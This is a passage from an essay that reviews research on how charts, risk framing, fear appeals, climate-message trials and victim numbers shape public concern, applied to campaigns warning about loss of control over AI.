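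There are good reasons not to read too much into the lack of attitude change. Many participants already strongly favored vaccination and had little room to become more favorable. The researchers deliberately included union data that pointed in different directions, so it is unsurprising that the average attitude did not change. They also added no argument or appeal, as a campaign normally would, and people who actively work through an argument are more likely to change their attitudes.

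Attitudes to AI probably resemble attitudes to unions more than attitudes to vaccination. Participants were less certain about unions and cared less about them, and their attitudes changed more between the two measurements, though in no consistent direction. Most people also rank AI well below other issues. A chart may influence such people, but the next chart may also reverse the effect.

In the same experiment, some participants saw only a line through the dots, while others also saw a spread of plausible alternative lines. Among people with strong attitudes, the spread seemed to reduce how far beliefs moved toward unwelcome data. They may have used it to find support for what they already thought. Some statistical models without this effect fitted the data about equally well, so the effect needs another test. If it is real, the wide uncertainty ranges that METR's chart needs to be honest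 would make it less convincing to the people who most doubt it. Uncertainty given in numbers seems to do less harm. Markant and colleagues cite five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues in which it reduced trust only slightly.

### Adding stories and human figures

People often put a story around a dry chart to make it more engaging, and Markant and colleagues summarize two studies of this approach. Heyer and colleagues found that charts in a narrative changed attitudes more than text did, but that asking people to predict the data first made no significant difference. Liem and colleagues tested visual stories about immigration and found small effects that varied with the viewer's background.

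*The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining charts with text, lists positive, mixed and negative results. In one study it cites, people spent more time on a chart's title than on any other part. In another, linking passages of an article to the matching parts of a chart made it more credible and helped readers spot misinformation. The title of METR's chart may therefore matter as much as the choice of axis.

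Designers also replace bars or dots with small human figures, hoping that readers will feel more for the people in the data. *Showing People Behind Data* (Jeremy Boy and colleagues, 2017) tested such designs with human rights data and found no clear increase in empathy. *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?* (Luiz Morais and colleagues, 2021) used larger samples and a richer design. Participants divided hypothetical money between groups of people in need, and the human figures had at best a small effect compared with a plain bar chart.

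A small effect could still pay for itself in a very large donation campaign, but the money was hypothetical, and most of these experiments get little closer to measuring actual behavior. People can also give up one argument for a decision without changing the decision. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting the false belief that vaccines cause autism did not change people's overall attitudes to vaccination or their intention to vaccinate.

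### The lake that stopped freezing

The best evidence against dismissing charts comes from experiments that Liu, Snell and colleagues report in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. They told 799 Americans about Townsville, an invented town whose residents skate on the local lake in winter. Half the participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers created the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10.

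The average rating was 6.6 for the temperature graphs and 7.5 for the lake graphs. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.25, so the standardized effect is 0.9 / 2.25 = 0.4, between small and medium by the usual convention. Ignoring ties, a random person who saw a lake graph would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a temperature graph about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought that the temperature had changed more, although its graph contained no temperatures.

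Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the lake graph's greater effect. People might have missed the trend among the scattered temperature points, so in one experiment the researchers added a trend line, but the lake graph still had more effect. They also repeated the study with records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, 7.76 for the lake graphs against 6.71 for the temperature graphs. People might have reacted emotionally to the lake because of skating, so the researchers labeled the same yes-or-no graph either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The freezing labels made a difference when the trend was hard to see, but little when it was clear.

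The researchers' main explanation is that a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, the underlying trend was gradual in both graphs, but 73% of people who saw a lake graph reported a point at which the pattern had clearly shifted, compared with 56% of people who saw temperatures. Those who reported such a point rated climate impact higher.

A statistical model made the same mistake. It assumes that there was one abrupt change and uses Bayes' rule to work out when it probably happened:

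P(change in year i | record) ∝ P(record | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the break, so the last term is the same for all of them. It then calculates, for each year, how probable the whole record would be if one pattern held before that year and another after it. For a lake, the pattern is the chance of freezing. If mostly frozen winters are followed by mostly unfrozen ones, a break in one of a few years fits the record much better than a break in any other year, so those years get most of the probability.

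The model's result is flatter for temperatures because they vary a lot from winter to winter. A slow rise can fit within that variation, so many years remain plausible as the point of change. When the researchers set the model to assume much less variation than there really was, it became more likely to find a sharp break in the temperature data too. The illusion may therefore come from the form of the data as well as from careless reading.

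This is a success for a chart, but a limited one. People spent about two minutes on the task and judged the effect on one town. They did not say how worried they were, which policies they supported or what they would do. The study also compared only two graphs, so it cannot show how much either would change the views of someone who had seen neither.

The approach also raises an ethical question. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the version published in Nature Human Behaviour, recommends it as a way to improve communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy." Every point on a lake graph can be accurate, but part of the extra effect seems to come from people seeing a sudden break that never happened. A communicator who knows this has to decide whether to correct that impression.

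An AI version of the lake graph might show, for each year, whether the best model could pass a particular medical exam. This would be easier to understand than a time horizon, but it would leave out details such as how narrowly a model failed and how well passing the exam predicts ability in medical work. Readers can see harm in the lake graph because the town loses its skating when the lake stops freezing. Passing an exam is not a loss, and there is no comparable record for loss of control over advanced AI.

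### Trust and personal relevance

In most of these experiments, participants had agreed to look at a chart and had little reason to ask who made it. Outside a study, people decide whether a chart deserves their attention. Evan Peck, Sofia Ayuso and Omar El-Etr studied that decision in *Data is Personal* (2019) through 42 interviews at a university, a construction site and a farmers' market in rural Pennsylvania. They asked people to rank ten charts about drug use by usefulness, then revealed the charts' sources and let people change their rankings.

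Education, political affiliation and personal experience all influenced how people responded to the charts. Someone who knows a person with an addiction sees a graph of overdoses differently from a designer, and may value a plain or clumsy chart because it concerns a familiar problem or place. The 42 interviews suggest that making a chart clearer will not help much if readers see no connection to their own lives. They cannot show how common each reaction is in Pennsylvania, let alone in the United States, and they measured which charts people found useful, not whether anyone changed their mind.

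METR's chart shows little that most people would connect to their own lives. A programmer might find a familiar task on it, but a nurse or a truck driver would not.

Trust in the people behind the data can matter more than skill in reading it. In *Viral Visualizations* (2021), Crystal Lee and colleagues studied American social media during the pandemic, analyzing how charts spread on Twitter and spending months observing Facebook groups that opposed mask rules. Members often knew a great deal about data. They downloaded official figures, debated how health departments counted cases and deaths, taught each other to make charts, and concluded that the government had exaggerated the danger. Their charts often used the same official data as the charts they opposed.

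The groups were not typical of the public, and observing them cannot prove that charts caused their opinions. But they clearly show that people can read a chart and still reject its usual interpretation. Better graph literacy would not have produced agreement, because the dispute was about which numbers mattered and whether officials deserved trust.

Witkin and Marcus understand METR's chart well but reject the conclusions that others draw from it, for reasons that deserve an answer. Many people are likely to ask a simpler question about who benefits from the chart. When a company that sells AI publishes a steep curve, readers may see it as a warning or as an advertisement. METR's non-profit status may help, but only if people know about it and think it matters.

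Numbers also give opponents an obvious target. Emerson and colleagues mention a 196-page report on sexual assault cases in Washington, D.C., in which about five pages of statistics drew most of the criticism. They warn that one successful challenge to a number can cast doubt on everything else in a report. A campaign that bases its argument on a single AI curve takes the same risk.

### Charts that became famous

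John Snow's map of cholera deaths in London in 1854, one of several charts that seem to have changed the world, usually gets too much credit. Emerson and colleagues recount that Snow, a doctor, mapped the deaths, noticed a cluster around the Broad Street water pump and used the map to persuade the local authorities to remove the pump's handle. But Snow already suspected the water and made his case to the authorities in person, and the famous map came afterward. The outbreak was also fading by then, partly because many residents had fled.

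Florence Nightingale's diagrams of deaths in the Crimean War may have helped change policy. They clearly showed that far more British soldiers died of disease than of wounds, and Nightingale used them in reports to members of Parliament. Her campaign led to a royal commission and eventually to changes in how hospitals were designed and run. But Nightingale was also famous, well connected and very persistent, so we can't tell how much the diagrams contributed.

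The clearest modern example of a chart leading to action on an enormous scale is a small graphic that listed diseases in poor countries and how many people each one killed. It ran beside a long 1997 article by the journalist Nicholas Kristof about children dying from dirty water. Bill Gates later told Kristof that the graphic had stuck with him rather than the article, and credited it with turning his and his wife's giving toward public health. The story rests on Gates's memory about ten years later, and other experiences surely contributed.

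Gates's response to the graphic is odd evidence about the public, however, because he had billions of dollars to act on it. Nightingale's first readers were also powerful enough to reform an army. A chart can have influence without starting a mass movement if it reaches a few people with that kind of power. METR's chart may work in much the same way, through the specialists and investors who follow it. If so, Ruth's lack of excitement would be weak evidence about its influence.

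The *Chicago Tribune* aimed at a wider audience. From 1883 it published yearly data on lynchings, which the journalist Ida B. Wells cited in speeches and articles. On September 1, 1901, the newspaper filled its front page with a table covering 3,000 lynchings over 20 years and demanded action from Congress. Emerson and colleagues say that the figures fed public outrage. Campaigners used the data as evidence for decades, but the evidence and the outrage were not enough to overcome opposition in Congress, which did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

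Other charts became salient symbols, meaning that they come easily to mind, evoke feeling and stand for a larger issue. It is hard to know whether such a chart influenced people through its data or through what it came to represent. A rough test is to ask what would be lost if the numbers were removed.

In March 2020, newspapers and health officials around the world used the slogan "flatten the curve" with a drawing of two humps, one tall and narrow, the other low and wide, and a line across them for hospital capacity. Most versions had no numbers on either axis, and the drawing was more an illustrated argument than a chart of data. It showed why slowing infections would help even if many people still caught the virus, and the slogan was an instruction. The drawing's effect on behavior is almost impossible to isolate, because it spread while schools were closing, deaths were rising and governments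 were ordering people to stay at home.

In 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction of a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures. Their graph became known as the "hockey stick" because it was fairly flat for hundreds of years and then rose sharply in the twentieth century. The United Nations climate panel featured it prominently in its 2001 report. Specialists could examine the data and the wide uncertainty in the earlier centuries, while most other people knew the shape and the nickname.

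Opponents of climate policy then attacked the graph's statistical methods, and committees of the US Congress investigated it. In a 2006 review, the National Research Council supported the finding that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, but it was less confident about earlier centuries. The dispute continued anyway, because the graph had come to symbolize the honesty of climate science as a whole. Its fame helped both sides, and the evidence does not show which gained more.

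Warming stripes, which the climate scientist Ed Hawkins popularized in 2018, go furthest in removing the data. Each stripe is one year, colored from dark blue for the coldest to dark red for the warmest. The standard version has no labels, axes or numbers, so a viewer cannot tell whether the temperature rose by half a degree or by five. People have put the stripes on scarves, buildings and football shirts, which they rarely do with line graphs. Anyone who buys a climate scarf probably cared about the climate already, so the stripes' popularity is better evidence that they help people express concern than that they create it.

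## Why a possible future harm feels less urgent than a present one

Ruth believes that AI could escape human control, yet she ranks it twelfth among national problems. Psychologists have offered four main reasons why people might respond weakly to a danger like this. The danger may feel too far away, stir too little emotion, remind them of death, or leave them with nothing useful to do. The remedy depends on the reason, so a campaigner who blames distance will describe harm close to home, while one who blames helplessness will describe a protest that worked.

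Hardly any of the experiments concern AI. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of judgment and from research on climate change, where psychologists have tested dozens of messages on very large samples.

### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. An AI takeover could feel distant to Ruth in all four ways. It is years off, it would start in a laboratory she will never visit, it threatens humanity rather than her street, and it may never happen. The survey by Eom and colleagues found that Americans saw AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves, which is consistent with social distance.

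Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s, holds that people think about near events in concrete terms and distant events in abstract ones. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about love and celebration, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there. The theory also holds that this difference affects judgments and behavior. If so, people might neglect loss of control over AI because it seems remote and therefore stays abstract.

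Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support the theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) retested its central claim with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments. They imagined either a near or a distant situation, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The theory predicts that people will choose the abstract description more often when the situation is distant.

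| Type of distance | Near version | Distant version | Effect in original study | Effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | About 3 miles away | A faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Someone similar to you | Someone very different | New design | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | New design | 0.03 |

All the effects are standardized. The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people like themselves. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

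The likelihood experiment is the closest to hypothetical risk. Participants imagined that a friend might need help moving house, with either a 95% or a 5% chance that the move would happen. The unlikely move felt much more distant to them, but they did not think about it any more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to reproduce an earlier finding about unlikely events, using larger samples than the original studies' 20 and 34 people.

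The evidence for other parts of the theory is no stronger. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected studies, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 of the 20 attempts failed.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 2026 project, defends the theory. It criticizes the project for inattentive participants, faulty translations and confusing instructions, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Inattention alone does not explain the poor results, because excluding the roughly 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question hardly changed the estimates. The effect of time may well be real, but if it is anywhere near 0.08, it cannot explain much of the public's response to AI.

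Distance could still reduce concern in some other way, since these experiments measured abstract thinking, not worry. People may care less about harm that comes later or happens to strangers. Climate research addresses this more directly, but the results are mixed. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues argued in 2023 that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant are not necessarily less willing to act.

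In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried to make the future feel closer to 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report about two possible climates in 2050. Others read the same content in an AI-generated letter, written as if from a stranger living then or from their own child, with the child's name and age included. Both letters increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The analysis excluded parents who had not opened both scenarios, and more of them were in the letter groups, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group. Still, it is striking that a message as personal as a letter from one's own child changed so little.

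People who doubt that a harm will happen can also be mistaken for people who feel it is far away. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely. If Ruth thinks the chance is tiny, her low ranking may be an honest judgment, and making the danger feel closer would not address her reasons for doubt.

### Fear of unfamiliar dangers

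In "Risk as Feelings" (2001), the economist George Loewenstein and three colleagues argued that people respond to a risk both by estimating it and by reacting to it emotionally. When the two conflict, people often act on the emotion. A nervous flyer may know that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight and still feel calm in the car. These emotions depend much more on how vividly people can picture the outcome and how soon it will come than on its probability.

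An experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published the same year shows how little probability can matter. They asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the typical answers were $1 and $18. People adjusted sensibly for probability when only money was at stake, but the thought of a shock was unpleasant enough that even a small chance seemed worth avoiding.

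A hypothetical danger can frighten people who think it improbable, provided they can picture it. An AI takeover is hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nothing in human experience resembles death by swarms of tiny machines, and that films offer killer robots instead, which can make a serious warning seem like entertainment. They also cite the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Most research on this effect tested memory for words, so it is only indirect evidence about worry or political action.

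Paul Slovic's work on risk perception leads to a rather different prediction. In 1987 Slovic summarized studies in which people rated 81 hazards on a range of qualities. Two groups of qualities accounted for much of the variation:

- Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who suffers from them.
- Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

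Hazards that scored high on dread also seemed riskier, and people wanted stricter regulation of them. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. In a related study of 30 activities and technologies, League of Women Voters members and students both ranked it as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Few of the League members or students can have been harmed by a reactor, so most of them feared nuclear power without having experienced that harm.

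Slovic's list did not include advanced AI, but losing control of it would probably score high too. The campaigners' description of that loss almost matches the definition of dread risk, and the technology is new and its workings are hard to observe. If so, people should find it alarming, and the polls on losing human oversight of AI suggest that many do.

The two lines of research are easier to reconcile if we separate dread, or how alarming a danger seems once somebody names it, from salience, or how often it comes to mind unprompted. Slovic's participants rated hazards that the researchers had listed, just as Ruth answers a pollster's question, so their answers show dread but not salience. When Rethink Priorities asked Britons about extinction risks, few named AI. Dread can explain the strong answers to direct questions, and the lack of anything to picture may help explain why so few people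 raise the subject themselves.

Familiar uses of AI may also calm people. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues found that telling people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power could make them judge its risks to be lower, even though they had learned nothing new about them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and homework may likewise judge AI to be less risky. That is a guess, and frequent users might equally well become more impressed by what AI can do and more worried about it.

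### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues give more weight to a different cause. They argue that extinction warnings fail because people avoid reminders of their own death. They base this on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and cultural beliefs.

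In a 1989 experiment, 22 American judges set bail in a hypothetical prostitution case. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers interpreted this to mean that thinking about death had made the judges harsher toward someone who broke moral rules.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing this kind of result. Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated a 1994 study in which writing about their own death made Americans favor the writer of a pro-American essay more strongly over the writer of a critical one. The effect did not appear across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the test. Defenders of the theory reanalyzed an early version of the data under stricter rules for including laboratories, and reported an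 effect where the original researchers had advised. The final paper found no such effect and concluded that the original result was either a false positive or dependent on conditions that nobody fully understands.

This failure weakens the theory but does not directly test what Trippenbach and colleagues say about AI. An essay study measures how people defend their country after a reminder of death, not whether they stop listening to a warning that could save their lives. Terror management researchers distinguish the two. They say that people who are consciously thinking about death may push the thought away, or may take practical steps to stay alive, as a safety campaigner would want.

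Trippenbach and colleagues infer their explanation from research on other subjects, including conversations about cancer care and advertising, and did not test it either. Messages about extinction did badly in their own message test, but the test cannot show whether death was the reason, because those messages also described something unfamiliar and hard to believe.

The antinuclear movement is the most awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues. Around a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to protest against nuclear weapons, and the movement's message was that everyone might die. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but by explaining the difference by familiarity, they concede that a message about mass death can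 mobilize people. The answer is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction warnings.

### Having something to do

The fourth explanation is that people who are afraid also need a way to reduce the danger. Researchers who study fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behavior by describing a threat, call this efficacy. It includes self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action will work.

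In 1965 Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave Yale students booklets urging them to get vaccinated against tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map with the health center marked and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. Students who read the more frightening booklets were not clearly more likely to get it. Another group received the map but no booklet, and none of them went. Some sense of threat therefore seemed necessary, but beyond that the practical details mattered more than extra fear. The groups were small, with about 30 students each.

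In Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and lose interest if it isn't. Otherwise, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, for instance by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. People could therefore deny an extinction warning because they feel helpless, even if they have no special aversion to death.

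The largest summary of the evidence is a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which combines results from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals had a standardized effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The effect was roughly twice as large for messages that included a statement about efficacy. But messages without one also worked on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These results are more favorable to fear appeals than one would expect from Witte's model.

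Most of these studies were about health, where the advice is usually something one person can do, such as take a test or wear a seat belt. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one. No similar individual action protects against loss of control over AI. A person can write to a politician or join a campaign, but the result depends on what thousands of other people do. Such action requires what psychologists call collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together.

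### Three large trials of climate messages

Climate change has the same difficulty, and three recent trials each tested many approaches to it by randomly assigning people to one approach or to a control group. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 on 7,624 American adults. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate*, tested 17, mostly different ones, on 31,324 Americans.

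| Trial | Approach | Main effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Making climate change feel closer | Belief up 2.3% |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | Policy support up 2.6% |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Gloomy facts about the consequences | Willingness to share information up 12.1% |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Imagining oneself in a bad future | Largest rise in intentions to act |
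| Goldwert and colleagues | Past successes and the rewards of joining in | Public advocacy up 10 points, political advocacy up 6 |

The 63-country trial also measured effort. Participants could search pages of numbers for certain combinations. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees. All three in the table appeared to reduce it, including the gloomy message that had done well on sharing.

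The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may just have wanted to finish the survey, so the reduction doesn't show that gloom makes people give up. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, five of the others increased tree planting, though some negative effects remained. About half of all participants had already planted the maximum of eight trees, so they could not plant more.

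The results count against the simple theory that bad news makes people turn away. The gloomy message made people more willing to share climate information, including many who doubted climate change. But it also reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, who may have reacted defensively or thought the message exaggerated.

Sinclair and colleagues' trial gives the best evidence for the role of feeling. In the most effective exercise, people imagined and wrote about their own life in a future made worse by a failure to act on climate change. This increased fear, anger and perceived risk, as well as intentions to take actions such as driving less, donating and volunteering. Imagining a good future did not detectably increase those intentions. None of the exercises about the future made climate change seem closer in time, place or social terms,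 so the successful ones must have worked in some other way.

Their results for efficacy are more mixed. Facts about how much various actions reduce emissions made people think those actions more effective but did not reliably make them intend to act. The two exercises that most increased people's confidence in their own ability, the letter to a child and a list of personal benefits, did raise intentions. So telling Ruth that letters to Congress work may not be enough if she doubts that she could write a good one. These findings are about intentions, which people often fail to carry out.

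Goldwert and colleagues paid more attention to collective action and included some real behavior. The approach that worked most consistently described how a youth group, the Sunrise Movement, had helped win American climate legislation. It also showed a video of climate marches and invited people to think about friendships they could form by taking part. Follow-up experiments suggested that evidence of success and the promise of enjoyment each contributed, but neither worked as well alone. A message combining threat, injustice and efficacy, which is closer to a classic fear appeal, was less effective.

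The university's publicity makes these effects sound larger than they were. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports a 30% increase in willingness to take public action, which is the 10-point rise in the table expressed as a share of the control group's score. The same article says the researchers expect the effects to be short-lived. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter responded, too few to tell whether the effects had lasted.

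Other approaches did best on the two most demanding outcomes. In the control group, 41% of participants wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered. An exercise that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27%, which implies that about 47% wrote one. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred produced the largest increase in real donations. Efficacy probably matters a good deal for joining a public campaign, but the trial does not show that a lack of it explains every kind of inaction.

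Longer contact with a message may help. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action through an app recorded civic and political actions, including reading and talking about the subject, at a 34% higher rate. This meant at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days instead of 16. The effect was modest, but it lasted beyond a single sitting.

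### How far the climate results apply to AI

Climate change and loss of control over AI are both large dangers that lie partly in the future and that no individual can prevent. But scientists have measured warming for decades, and people already see floods and heat waves on the news, so a gloomy climate message reminds them of something familiar. A gloomy message about AI takeover has to persuade readers that it could happen at all. The increase in sharing seen with gloomy climate messages therefore might not carry over to AI, and the loss of support among doubters could matter more, because there may be more of them.

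Starting opinions about climate change and AI also differ. Average belief in climate change in the 63-country trial was already 85.7 out of 100, so no message could have raised it much. Opinions about AI takeover are probably less settled, so a message about it might have larger effects at first, but those effects could also fade or reverse more easily.

Even within climate research, results may not transfer from one country to another. UVA Darden's *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action* reports that a message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The study had only 411 Romanian participants, divided among 12 groups, so chance could explain much of that difference. This result is too uncertain to guide a climate campaign in Romania, and it is even weaker support for a campaign about AI.

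The successful message about collective action needs examples of success. Climate campaigners can point to a law they helped pass and to visible solar panels on roofs. AI campaigners would need honest examples of public pressure changing AI policy, or examples from other fields. Stanford's *What actually motivates people to take climate action* suggests why examples from other fields might help. It reports a June 2026 study in which confidence that government can handle complex environmental problems was the strongest predictor of climate engagement, and it cites air traffic control and the reduction of ozone-damaging chemicals as government successes. People who are already active may have more faith in government, so the study does not prove that raising confidence would raise engagement. Success with the ozone layer also does not show that governments could control advanced AI.

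Climate and AI also differ in what a worried person can do. Someone worried about the climate can fly less and know that this reduces emissions slightly. It is much less clear what Ruth would achieve by giving up her chatbot. The results on petitions, letters and donations are therefore more relevant to AI than those on diet or travel.

The most useful lesson for AI campaigns is probably that a message's success depends heavily on which outcome is measured. A campaign would have chosen the gloomy climate message if it counted shares, but dropped it if it counted trees planted. Expertise was little help in predicting this. When Vlasceanu and colleagues' collaborators asked academics and members of the public to predict the American results, the academics did better on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

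## Numbers, single victims and photographs

Human extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, yet Ruth ranks AI twelfth among her concerns. If her concern rose in proportion to the number of lives at risk, even a small chance of an AI takeover would trouble her more than prices or crime. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths gives an expected toll of 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Her ranking would not surprise psychologists who study how people respond to large losses of life.

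### How feeling grows with the number harmed

*If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes psychic numbing, a weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. Slovic considers two views of how people ought to value lives. On one view, every life counts equally, so saving a hundred people is worth a hundred times as much as saving one. On the other, very large losses might count for even more, because they threaten the survival of a whole community, with extinction as the extreme case. Slovic argues that people's feelings follow neither view.

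A simple formula can describe a response that grows too slowly:

v(n) = n^β

Here n is the number of people harmed, v is the strength of the response and β (beta) sets how quickly the response grows. Every life counts equally when β = 1, but when β is below 1, each additional person harmed adds less than the one before. If β = 0.5, the response is the square root of the number harmed, so it grows tenfold when a hundred times as many people are harmed.

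| Deaths | Response if β = 1 | Response if β = 0.5 | Added by one more death if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

On the same assumption, a catastrophe that kills eight billion people would feel only about 32 times as bad as one that kills eight million, although it kills a thousand times as many. A campaigner who switches from "millions could die" to "everyone could die" would therefore make the threat feel worse, but by much less than the increase in deaths.

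The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and a flat curve does not necessarily mean that people have stopped feeling anything. Psychologists often measure the response by donations, and someone who gives $5 to help one child cannot give $5 million to help a million children. Part of the flattening may therefore come from limits on what people can afford.

People also respond to proportions. Ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more alarm than ten deaths spread across a country of millions. By that rule, extinction should alarm people most, since it kills 100% of the group.

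Slovic's most striking evidence comes from two mass killings. In 1994 killers in Rwanda murdered some 800,000 people in about 100 days, and early in the slaughter the United Nations cut its peacekeeping force there from 2,500 to 270. Ten years later, during the mass killing in Darfur, ABC's nightly news covered the subject for 18 minutes in all of 2004, NBC's for five and CBS's for three. These cases are consistent with psychic numbing, but also with other explanations. Governments had strategic reasons to stay out, and a viewer who saw three minutes of coverage in a year may have known too little to become numb. Slovic accepts that the psychological account needs more testing.

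### One child or millions

If large numbers don't move people, a campaigner might do better by describing one person. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to respond more to one named person than to a statistic about many. The usual example is "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 from the public.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) describe the best-known experiment in *Sympathy and callousness*. They gave 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each to fill in a survey about technology products. Each person then opened a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children, which would spend it on the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia. Some letters gave statistics about hunger, while others showed a photograph of one little girl and a short description of her. People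 gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about the girl.

Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This group gave $1.26 after reading the statistics and $1.36 after reading the girl's story. The lesson largely removed the difference by reducing donations to the girl, and it did not increase donations after the statistics. In another study by the same researchers, putting statistics next to the girl's story also reduced donations. A campaigner who adds figures to a personal story to be responsible might therefore weaken it.

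There was reason for caution even then, because each of the four groups had only about 30 people and the gap of $1.66 was about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change in a letter's contents. The researchers also asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt. Those who read about the girl did not report reliably stronger feelings, although sympathy was supposed to explain their generosity.

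Later evidence has mostly not supported the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victims and helping them, equivalent to a standardized effect of about 0.1. Identifying a single person increased helping slightly, while identifying a group seemed, if anything, to reduce giving. The largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When small studies find large effects and large studies find none, a common reason is that journals have published the studies that found an effect and left out those that didn't.

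The meta-analysts looked for publication bias and saw little sign of it. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies, found moderate evidence of bias and put the average correlation at 0.002. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the experiment with the little girl, using a modified procedure. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and identifying the victim could plausibly explain at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's responses.

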